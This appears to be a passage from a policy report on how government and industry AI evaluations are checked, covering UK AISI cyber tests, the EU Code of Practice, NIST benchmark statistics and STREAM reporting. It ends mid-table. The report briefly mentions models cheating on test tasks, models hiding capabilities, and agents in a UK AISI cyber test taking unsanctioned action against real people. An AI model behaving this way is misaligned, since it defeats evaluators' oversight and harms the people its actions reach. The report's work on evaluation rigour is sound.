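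The simulations behind UK AISI's April result had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, poorly defended systems once it has been given network access, and writes that it "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against well-defended ones. It also treats the model's failure in the second simulation as weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computing rather than the industrial equipment. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

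The post omits some details that someone checking the result would want: how many puzzles there were, whether the model's safeguards were on, and whether anyone examined the three successful attempts for shortcuts. The last omission looks more important since the July finding about cheating, although nothing suggests that those three successes were false. A separate paper describes the simulation in more detail, but few outsiders could repeat the test because Anthropic has not released the model generally.

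### What the EU Code requires of evaluations

In the EU, the developer must meet the testing standards. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and adds further duties for the most capable models because of their "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter that turns these further duties into specific commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act, but can use other appropriate methods to do so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

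Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have three properties:

- **Internal validity**: the result is sound within the test itself. A scoring program that counts shortcuts as successes would undermine it.
- **External validity**: the result holds outside the test. Success against an undefended network, for example, may not carry over to a defended one.
- **Reproducibility**: another team with the same materials and method would get similar results.

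NIST's quality standard for analytic results includes only a version of the third. The Code therefore sets a stricter standard for tests, though it applies to companies' evaluations, not to what governments publish.

It is much less clear how a developer proves that it has met the standard. The subject still seemed unsettled two months before the Code came out, when the research organisation RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). The paper collects practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology that might help with all three properties.

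The Code is more specific about elicitation. Signatories must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and try to stop a model from hiding what it can do. The effort should match what a likely attacker could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That might involve giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has drawn up an outline safety framework based on the Code, with lighter or fuller evaluations triggered at set points during development, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and safety margins.

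Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, and give them adequate access. That can include access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

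Both exceptions are defensible. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and an absolute rule could delay a harmless model because nobody was free to test it. But the developer may rely on its own tests to show that two models are comparable, and an outside evaluator would be there to check those tests. A company could also fail to find an evaluator because it started looking late and made little effort. Much depends on how strictly the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, interprets "reasonable".

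Under the Code, signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office but are expected to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator may therefore see far more of the evidence than the public does.

### The AI Office and the scientific panel

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks at EU level or to judge whether the developer complies with the Act when the developer's information isn't enough. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code,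 and appoint independent experts to run the tests.

Some of those experts may come from the scientific panel, which the Commission selects and which must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the office on testing methods. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, and the alert may lead to an evaluation.

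These powers are considerably stronger than CAISI's, because CAISI depends on developers' agreement. How well they work is unknown. By November 2026, no Article 92 evaluation or qualified alert appeared to have become public. There may still have been some, because Article 92 does not require the office to publish its findings.

The clearest public example of the office's own testing predates these powers. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the international network that ran the cyber tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). So it had some technical capacity a year before enforcement began, though testing a model with partners is much easier than testing one against the wishes of a company that may challenge the result in court.

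### The network's guidance

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 they reported that they had agreed on some principles, which UK AISI lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. These include that evaluators should build in quality checks even when resources are short, and that reports should describe the methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results.

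In July they followed this with their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks scored by software, without a person judging each answer. It builds on NIST's draft testing practices and covers the evaluator's steps in order: defining what to measure, choosing a benchmark and inspecting its questions, designing the procedure, running it and looking for bugs.

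Its most useful advice may be about elicitation. Evaluators often try different prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. If they do this with the same questions they use for the final score, they may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The document calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups:

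| Group | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | A small number, such as 2 to 5 questions | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning set | 70–80% | Improving prompts and settings |
| Evaluation set | 20–30% | The final score only |

The split makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the evaluator keeps only 50 questions for the final score, the margin grows to about 13 points, which may be too wide to separate two leading models. A footnote in the document partly addresses this by describing the percentages as a rule of thumb and noting that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

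Evaluators should also keep complete records of each run, including the model version, the company that served it and the exact code. When an AI model does the scoring, they should compare a sample of its judgements with human ones. They should check whether their early results roughly match the developer's, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score.

The document excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and the uplift that people get from a model. These include many of the evaluations that worry officials. The Mythos Preview simulation tested an agent, so the guidance doesn't formally cover it, although many of the practices would still apply. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, which is a large omission. It does tell evaluators to define in advance what they mean to measure, which limits what they can reasonably claim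 later.

The members plan to work on agents next. Some have published their own views on questions that the network left open, which UK AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute favours as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, while withholding material such as dangerous datasets and jailbreak techniques. The French institute recommends that evaluators with little money first work out which results would change a decision. These are the views of individual institutes, not network policy.

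### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint tests, and the one from November 2024 provides the best evidence on whether laboratories agree. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore's score was originally 89.9%. After debugging, the results that NIST published were much closer:

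| Laboratory | Score after debugging |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 |

An error of about 6 points on such a simple benchmark is worrying because a laboratory working alone might have published it. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores is small, but a difference of that size between laboratories could change which of two models scores higher. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were only about a point apart on GPQA-Diamond.

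The agreement after debugging is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people search hardest for a bug when their result differs from everyone else's. If all three laboratories had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and they would have had little reason to look for it.

On another benchmark, the reading test SQuAD2.0, the laboratories followed the same general strategy but deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The British and Singaporean teams did not use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that choices like these can significantly affect results. The participants also discussed pre-registration, in which researchers settle their plan before collecting data. The July 2026 document calls pre-registration best practice only in its glossary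 and does not include it in any of its recommended steps.

The next exercise, in February 2025, compared tests across ten languages and compared human scoring with scoring by AI models, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Korea AISI summarises the main difficulties as subjective scoring, imperfect translation and the limits of automated evaluation.

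The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. On the leak and fraud tests, agents behaved safely in only about 40% of English cases. UK AISI reports that the highest rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the highest rates reached about 99%. UK AISI warns that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

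Those figures compare languages and models, so they are little evidence of whether two laboratories would agree on the same agent test. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), separately analyses varied prompts and bugs in the virtual machines. Agent tests have more parts that can vary than a maths quiz does, so laboratories probably disagree more about them, but the published evidence of agreement is mostly about simpler tests.

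### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing evidence and runs no tests of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. According to UK AISI, which was the secretariat when the project began in 2024, his drafting team drew on expertise from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report concludes, which at least formally protects them from a government that dislikes a finding.

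The International AI Safety Report uses preprints and company reports as well as peer-reviewed papers, because AI research moves too fast to rely on peer-reviewed papers alone. Under its stated criteria, a good source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier work, explains its methods and limitations, and deals fairly with objections. The report also considers whether a source has been influential, which is a little risky because an evaluation can become influential by being alarming or by coming from a famous laboratory.

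These criteria depend on judgement. The report has no numerical scale for grading evaluations and doesn't re-run them. Where experts disagree, it describes the disagreement. It is probably the most useful document of its kind for an official who wants to know how a single test fits with the rest of the evidence, but it is much less useful for checking a particular score, because reviewers are unlikely to find a bug in a test by reading a summary of it.

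The report also isn't fully independent of the other systems. UK AISI supports it and publishes evaluations that it can cite, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter. Neither arrangement is improper in such a small field, but agreement between the Code and the report shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

### How the systems compare

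| System | Who reviews | When | What the public gets | How an error gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Managers and technical reviewers, mostly inside NIST | Before publication | The report, usually without results for each task | A formal request and appeal, if the guidelines cover the report |
| UK AISI | An assurer and an approver, if it follows the AQuA Book | Throughout the work and at sign-off | Selected results and some methods | The institute decides, with no formal request procedure in the AQuA Book |
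| EU Code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Before release and at later trigger points | Summaries, where they help with systemic risks | The developer updates its report, and the AI Office can investigate |
| Network joint tests | The participating laboratories | During the exercise | A joint report | The laboratories debug and update their scores |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert reviewers and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies | Before each edition | The full report | The writers revise later editions |

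The British approach to errors relies on officials' willingness to admit them. The AQuA Book cites a mistake that the Department for Education made in the school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department investigated internally, then commissioned and published an independent review. UK AISI showed similar openness in 2026 when it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But that was a containment failure, and it isn't certain that the institute would be as open about a wrong score.

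UK AISI calculated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Faster progress can explain such a revision even if the first estimate contained no mistake. Readers can only tell a new trend from a corrected error if the institute explains what changed, ideally showing the old and new figures together, as in the table that gives Singapore's maths score as "updated from 89.9".

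The systems would respond differently if a tester accidentally reported a modified model's score as the original's, a mistake like the one in NIST's cryptography table. In the United States, the model's developer could file a request and get a written answer. In Britain, the assurer might notice the mistake before publication, but after that the developer could only write to UK AISI, with no guarantee of a reply. Under the EU Code, the tester would often be the developer itself, which might be slow to look for a mistake that made its model seem safer. An outside evaluator or the AI Office could find it by testing the released version. A joint test could expose the mistake sooner because the other laboratories' scores would differ, unless they had all downloaded the same modified copy.

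## Testing practice and statistical uncertainty

Reviewers need a description of good practice to check an AI evaluation against. The draft NIST AI 800-2 provides one for the most common kind of evaluation, a benchmark that software runs and scores. A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. Both came out in early 2026 and are voluntary.

### The draft step by step

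CAISI released the 800-2 draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems, though NIST also wanted comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists. The draft covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a long response from a group of researchers, quotes many of the practices within each stage.

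Suppose a tax agency wants to choose between two models to answer its staff's questions about tax law. Its evaluators start by defining a specific objective, such as "compare how often each model answers staff questions correctly". "Find out which model is better" would be too vague because it doesn't specify what to count. If a single bad answer could do serious harm, the evaluators may care more about each model's worst answers than about its average performance. The draft lists tests of best-case and worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

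The evaluators then look for a benchmark that fits the objective. A public set of law exam questions would be cheap, but its questions differ from the ones staff ask, and the models may have trained on them. The draft covers this second problem, called contamination, at this point, before anyone has spent money on running the test.

In the second stage, the evaluators design a protocol, meaning all the settings and procedures of the test. The draft gives four principles for this: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is its term for elicitation. These can conflict. For example, giving two models the same prompt makes the comparison cleaner, but the prompt may happen to suit one of them. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and resolves part of this conflict.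 It recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

The evaluators also decide how many times each model will try each question, which the draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They then run the test, track the results and look for bugs.

In the third stage, evaluators analyze the results statistically and then share the details. The draft names two sources of variation in a score: a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. It also warns that the prompt format and task conditions can shift results in ways that the statistics don't capture. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and it lists the release of transcripts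 (full records of what the model did) as an emerging practice.

Finally, the evaluators should limit their claims to what they tested. The tax agency could report that a model answered 84% of 300 income tax questions correctly, but not that the model understands tax law.

CAISI doesn't always follow this advice. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published about three months after the draft, gave average scores but no results for individual questions. This doesn't contradict the draft, which asks evaluators only to "consider" publishing those results, but an agency that recommends a practice could reasonably adopt it before others do.

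No final version of 800-2 seems to have appeared by late November 2026, and the international network's guidance still linked to the initial draft in July. NIST has meanwhile started consultations on two other documents. One describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The other covers uplift studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February.

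### What commenters asked for

NIST took comments on 800-2 until 31 March 2026. It didn't plan to publish them, and it doesn't seem to have published a reply. The comments discussed here are public because the commenters released them, so they may not be typical of what NIST received. Without a reply or a final version, nobody outside NIST can tell whether the comments changed anything.

The Princeton researchers argued that the draft pays too much attention to accuracy and too little to reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the full study, which by then covered 15 models and two benchmarks. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

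- **Consistency**: whether the agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness**: whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability**: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety**: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

Their measure of consistent outcomes shows what an average can hide. If p is an agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, its consistency on that task is

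(2p − 1)².

Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three has the same 70% accuracy as an agent with a 70% chance of success on every task, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.16. A manager could avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it those three tasks, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it can fail on any task.

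Five runs per task are rather few for this measure, because chance makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With five runs, the second agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16. This error matters more when judging whether an agent is consistent enough to use than when comparing agents that all had five runs.

Princeton University's comment reports that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real faults well, such as a tool timing out, but harmless rewording of a request could make them fail. Most could not predict which tasks they would get right. On τ-bench, which simulates a customer service job, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

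This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence of how much. Rabanser and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they used few benchmarks. Their overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and other weights could change the trend. They leave safety out because averaging would still give a high score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time. They also describe the metrics as independent of accuracy, which is only partly true. An agent that succeeds in 98% of its runs can't have an outcome consistency below about 0.92, so some of the measured reliability must rise as accuracy approaches 100%.

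The group mainly asked NIST to treat reliability as a theme throughout the guidance, not as an optional extra. One of its more specific recommendations was to make repeated runs a basic requirement. This is easier to accept for a short quiz, which is inexpensive to run five times, than for a long cyber simulation that uses 100 million tokens per attempt, where the evaluator may have to choose between more runs and more tasks. The researchers also wanted reports to distinguish assistants whose work a person checks from agents that act alone, since 90% accuracy may be fine for the former and far too low for the latter.

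Eighteen civil-society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), were more worried about the first stage, when evaluators define what to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, in which buyers of different races are told about different neighbourhoods. The alliance concluded that evaluators make the most important decisions at this first stage. A model could match homes to budgets very accurately and still steer people by race, and a well-run accuracy test wouldn't detect the steering.

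In the housing test, staff who read the raw data also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance worried that the supplier might withdraw the AI model that did the scoring, which would break the whole test.

The signatories of NFHA's letter asked NIST to add tests for discrimination to the practice on objectives, to have evaluators document whether a benchmark can detect discrimination, and to support new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice. The letter doesn't give the number of models or prompts, or any rates of bias, so it supports the point about method much better than any claim about how biased the models are. They also asked NIST to "require" some things, which voluntary guidance can't do. The Box Commons, a smaller group, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to consider the non-technical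 readers who will use evaluation results for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance.

### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), starts from the draft's two sources of variation. CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published it in February 2026. It distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

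The two usually have similar estimates but different uncertainties. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model tries each one K times. The variance of its mean score (the square of the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary by chance) is

B/n + W/(nK).

B is the between-question variance, which is large if some questions are much harder for the model than others. W is the within-question variance, which is large if the model often answers the same question right on one try and wrong on the next.

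For benchmark accuracy, only W/(nK) applies, because every run of the benchmark uses the same questions. Their difficulty affects every run equally, so it can't make scores differ between runs. A fresh set of questions drawn from the wider class might be unusually easy or hard, and B/n accounts for that variation.

Take a model that scores 90% on 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. With one try per question, B and W have to add up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose that B is 0.06 and W is 0.03. The 95% margins of error are then:

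| Tries per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.4 points | ±4.2 points |
| 5 | ±1.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| 10 | ±0.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 100 | ±0.2 points | ±3.4 points |

Repeated tries on each question soon make the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but they barely improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. To get the margin of error for generalized accuracy much below 3.4 points, evaluators need more questions, and halving it would take about four times as many. Evaluators also need more than one try per question to calculate the ±2.4 in the top row, because otherwise they can't tell how much of the variation is B and how much is W.

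The right margin depends on the claim. When CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, both used the same questions, so the narrower margin applied. With ten tries per question, a 3-point gap between the two scores would suggest a difference in the harness or settings, even though it would be well within the wider margin for generalized accuracy. An official who wants to know how a model handles graduate-level science needs the wider margin. Readers can't tell which margin a "±" refers to unless it is labeled.

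### When 91% doesn't beat 90%

In CAISI's table, V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. Suppose two models got those scores with one try per question. If the 198 questions are a sample from a wider class of questions, the standard error of the first score is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 points, and the 95% interval for the first model's accuracy on that class is about 86% to 94%. The second model's 91% is inside that range, so the scores don't show which model is better.

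Checking whether a rival's score falls inside an interval is only a rough test, because the rival's score is uncertain too. If two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The difference here is 1 point, with a margin of error of about 5.8 points.

But the scores aren't independent if both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question removes much of the luck in which questions were selected, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. The two scores correspond to about 178 and 180 right answers. Suppose both models got 174 questions right and 14 wrong, only the first got another 4 right, and only the rival got the remaining 6. The comparison then depends on the 10 questions where the models differ, and the margin for the difference falls from 5.8 points to about 3.1. That is still larger than the rival's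 1-point lead, so the lead could be due to chance.

Pairing can change the conclusion when the lead is larger. If the rival got 186 right, or 94%, it would lead by 4 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of 5.4 points, so the result looks inconclusive. If the two models again disagreed on 10 questions, with the rival right on 9 and the first model right on 1, pairing would reduce the margin to 3.1 points and the lead would be clear. Pairing narrows the margin only because the models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, and it would not help if their mistakes were unrelated.

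Readers need the results for each question to do this calculation, because a table of averages isn't enough. This is the most practical argument for the draft's suggestion about sharing results.

Comparing many models also makes false findings more likely. A table of 22 models contains 231 possible pairs. If all 22 were equally good, a test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time would still be expected to find about 12 differences. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study that includes two safety benchmarks, corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the others as exploratory. Evaluators who publish league tables could do the same.

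### What a mixed model adds

AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, which are well established in other fields, though few AI evaluators use them. A simple version, like CAISI's item response model for V4 Pro, includes an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question.

The method estimates a separate ability for each AI model. It treats the difficulties of the test items as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. It is called "mixed" because the abilities are fixed quantities and the difficulties are random ones. "Generalized linear" means it uses the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%.

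The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy by averaging the model's chance of success over the whole distribution of question difficulty. A model might have a 90% chance on a question of average difficulty. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, its accuracy over the whole class of questions is about 80%, because the hard questions lower its chance of success by more than the easy ones raise it.

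NIST's *New Report* summarises results from applying the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods but narrower intervals. The simple average, which does not separate the sources of variation, gave the widest intervals, which were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model beats another may be supported only for benchmark accuracy.

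The estimated difficulties showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model that passes the "expert" questions could also pass those labeled easier.

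Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate B from W. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question (lower W), but their performance varied more from question to question (higher B). The reverse was true on the fallacies. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore lean towards adding new questions for the first task, while repeated tries would help relatively more on the second.

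### When the method fails

The mixed model's extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST claims good results only when the model is "well specified", meaning that its assumptions roughly fit the data. The method gives evaluators some ways to check this, but several common situations could still make its intervals too narrow or its estimates wrong.

Question difficulty may not follow a bell curve. If half the questions are trivial and the other half nearly impossible, a single curve describes neither half well. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of curves to model a single system's success rates. With five tries per task, its estimates stayed close to a reference based on 80 tries. This is encouraging for evaluators with small budgets, although the result depends on the benchmarks tested.

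A simple mixed model also assumes that a hard question is hard for every AI model. Contamination and specialisation both break this assumption, because a question that is hard for most models can be easy for one that has seen the answer or is specialised for that kind of task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, warns that an apparent difference between agents may be an interaction between particular agents and particular tasks. The rankings it discusses also change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the scoring model and the way evaluators build the held-out set. Evaluators can add interactions to the mixed model, but estimating them requires more data.

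Questions may also come in groups. Suppose a benchmark of 200 questions has 20 passages with ten questions on each, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. If the correlation between results on questions about the same passage is 0.3, the 200 questions carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error on a score of 90% is then about 8 points, rather than the 4 points evaluators would report if they treated all 200 questions as independent.

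Simpler formulas for the margin of error are unreliable when scores are very high. If a model answers all 30 questions on a maths test correctly, its results have no variation, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. An exact calculation shows that its true success rate could still be as low as about 88%. This problem matters more as models approach perfect scores on older benchmarks, as several did on the maths tests in CAISI's report on V4 Pro.

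The hardest assumption to check is that the questions resemble a random sample from some wider class. Benchmark authors usually write the questions they can think of rather than drawing them at random, and they may keep those that current models get wrong or that software can easily score. The wider class is then hard to describe, and the interval around generalized accuracy applies only to questions chosen in the same way, however much data is collected from the benchmark.

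### Precise answers to the wrong question

Random sampling does not ensure that a test measures the right thing. DualChem, for example, tests a model's answers, not how much the model helps a novice. A similar quiz with 10,000 questions could measure accuracy to within 1 point, but it would still provide no evidence about novices.

A study of people would address the question directly, but much less precisely. If 20 novices attempted a harmless substitute task with the model and 20 without it, and 50% and 25% succeeded, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 13 points, which is small enough to detect a 25-point difference. Such studies are slow and expensive, so officials will often have to act on the quiz results, which they should treat as indirect evidence even when the margin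 of error is small.

The problem extends well beyond chemistry. Kili Technology, a company whose platform runs custom benchmarks, reports that a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks found widespread gaps in construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its developers never showed that it does, but officials shouldn't assume a benchmark is valid because it is well known. The review covered benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show how often government evaluations have the same weakness.

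Automated scoring probably makes the problem worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating can lead evaluators to measure what software can score rather than what they wanted to know. Developers may then train their models to do well on those measures.

Evidence of validity has to come from outside the benchmark. Evaluators can check whether models with higher scores also do better at the real task, whether experts agree that the questions cover it, and whether the result holds when the format changes. Keller and colleagues at CAISI list as an open question how well pre-release tests predict a model's performance, risks and effects after release. Without evidence of validity for a given benchmark, an official can rely on its error margins when comparing scores on similar questions, but not when deciding whether a model is dangerous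 or fit for a particular job.

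## What developers disclose about their own evaluations

Developers publish many test results but much less about how they got them, and most readers have little more than the system card to help them judge those results. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) checked 12 system cards for eight kinds of information that help readers interpret a score, such as the harness and budget. None of the cards fully reported any of the eight.

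### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a detailed checklist of what a system card should say about each evaluation. Its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the three lead authors separately expanded a co-author's earlier checklist and merged their drafts. They then took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tried a near-final version on two real reports, and the team rewrote the parts that had confused them.

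The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which model version the testers used, and which safeguards were on |
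| Performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion |

A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for also meeting all or most of its other requirements. For the criterion on scores, the minimum is to state whether the test could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them, and disclose whether it set them before running the test. In the model answer, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for such skills. Readers can then interpret a score of 75% and see that the developer did not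 change the threshold afterwards.

Developers get credit only for information in the report itself, so citing the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. They can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it.

STREAM assesses only the reporting. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a report could meet the standard even if its evaluations were badly flawed.

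### Three reports scored against it

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

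For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by vote, and asked the companies for objections. They don't report how often the two analysts agreed. All three had also helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to check. Outsiders might apply the criteria differently.

Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but their descriptions of individual tests scored much lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on another. The Opus 4 report reached at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

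These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, which makes Gemini look better than it should.)

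The format of a virology test in OpenAI's o3 report obscured the model's improvement over the older o1. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question, and both models scored 59%. When SecureBio, the group behind the test, later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did disclose its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, but a reader of the report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

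### A larger sample with outside coders

Angulo and colleagues registered their plan before coding 38 documents. Two coders took the first capability score in each document and recorded whether eight kinds of information about it were complete, partial or absent. The table gives the share of documents with complete information, followed in brackets by the share with at least a mention.

| Information about the score | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) |
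|---|---|---|---|
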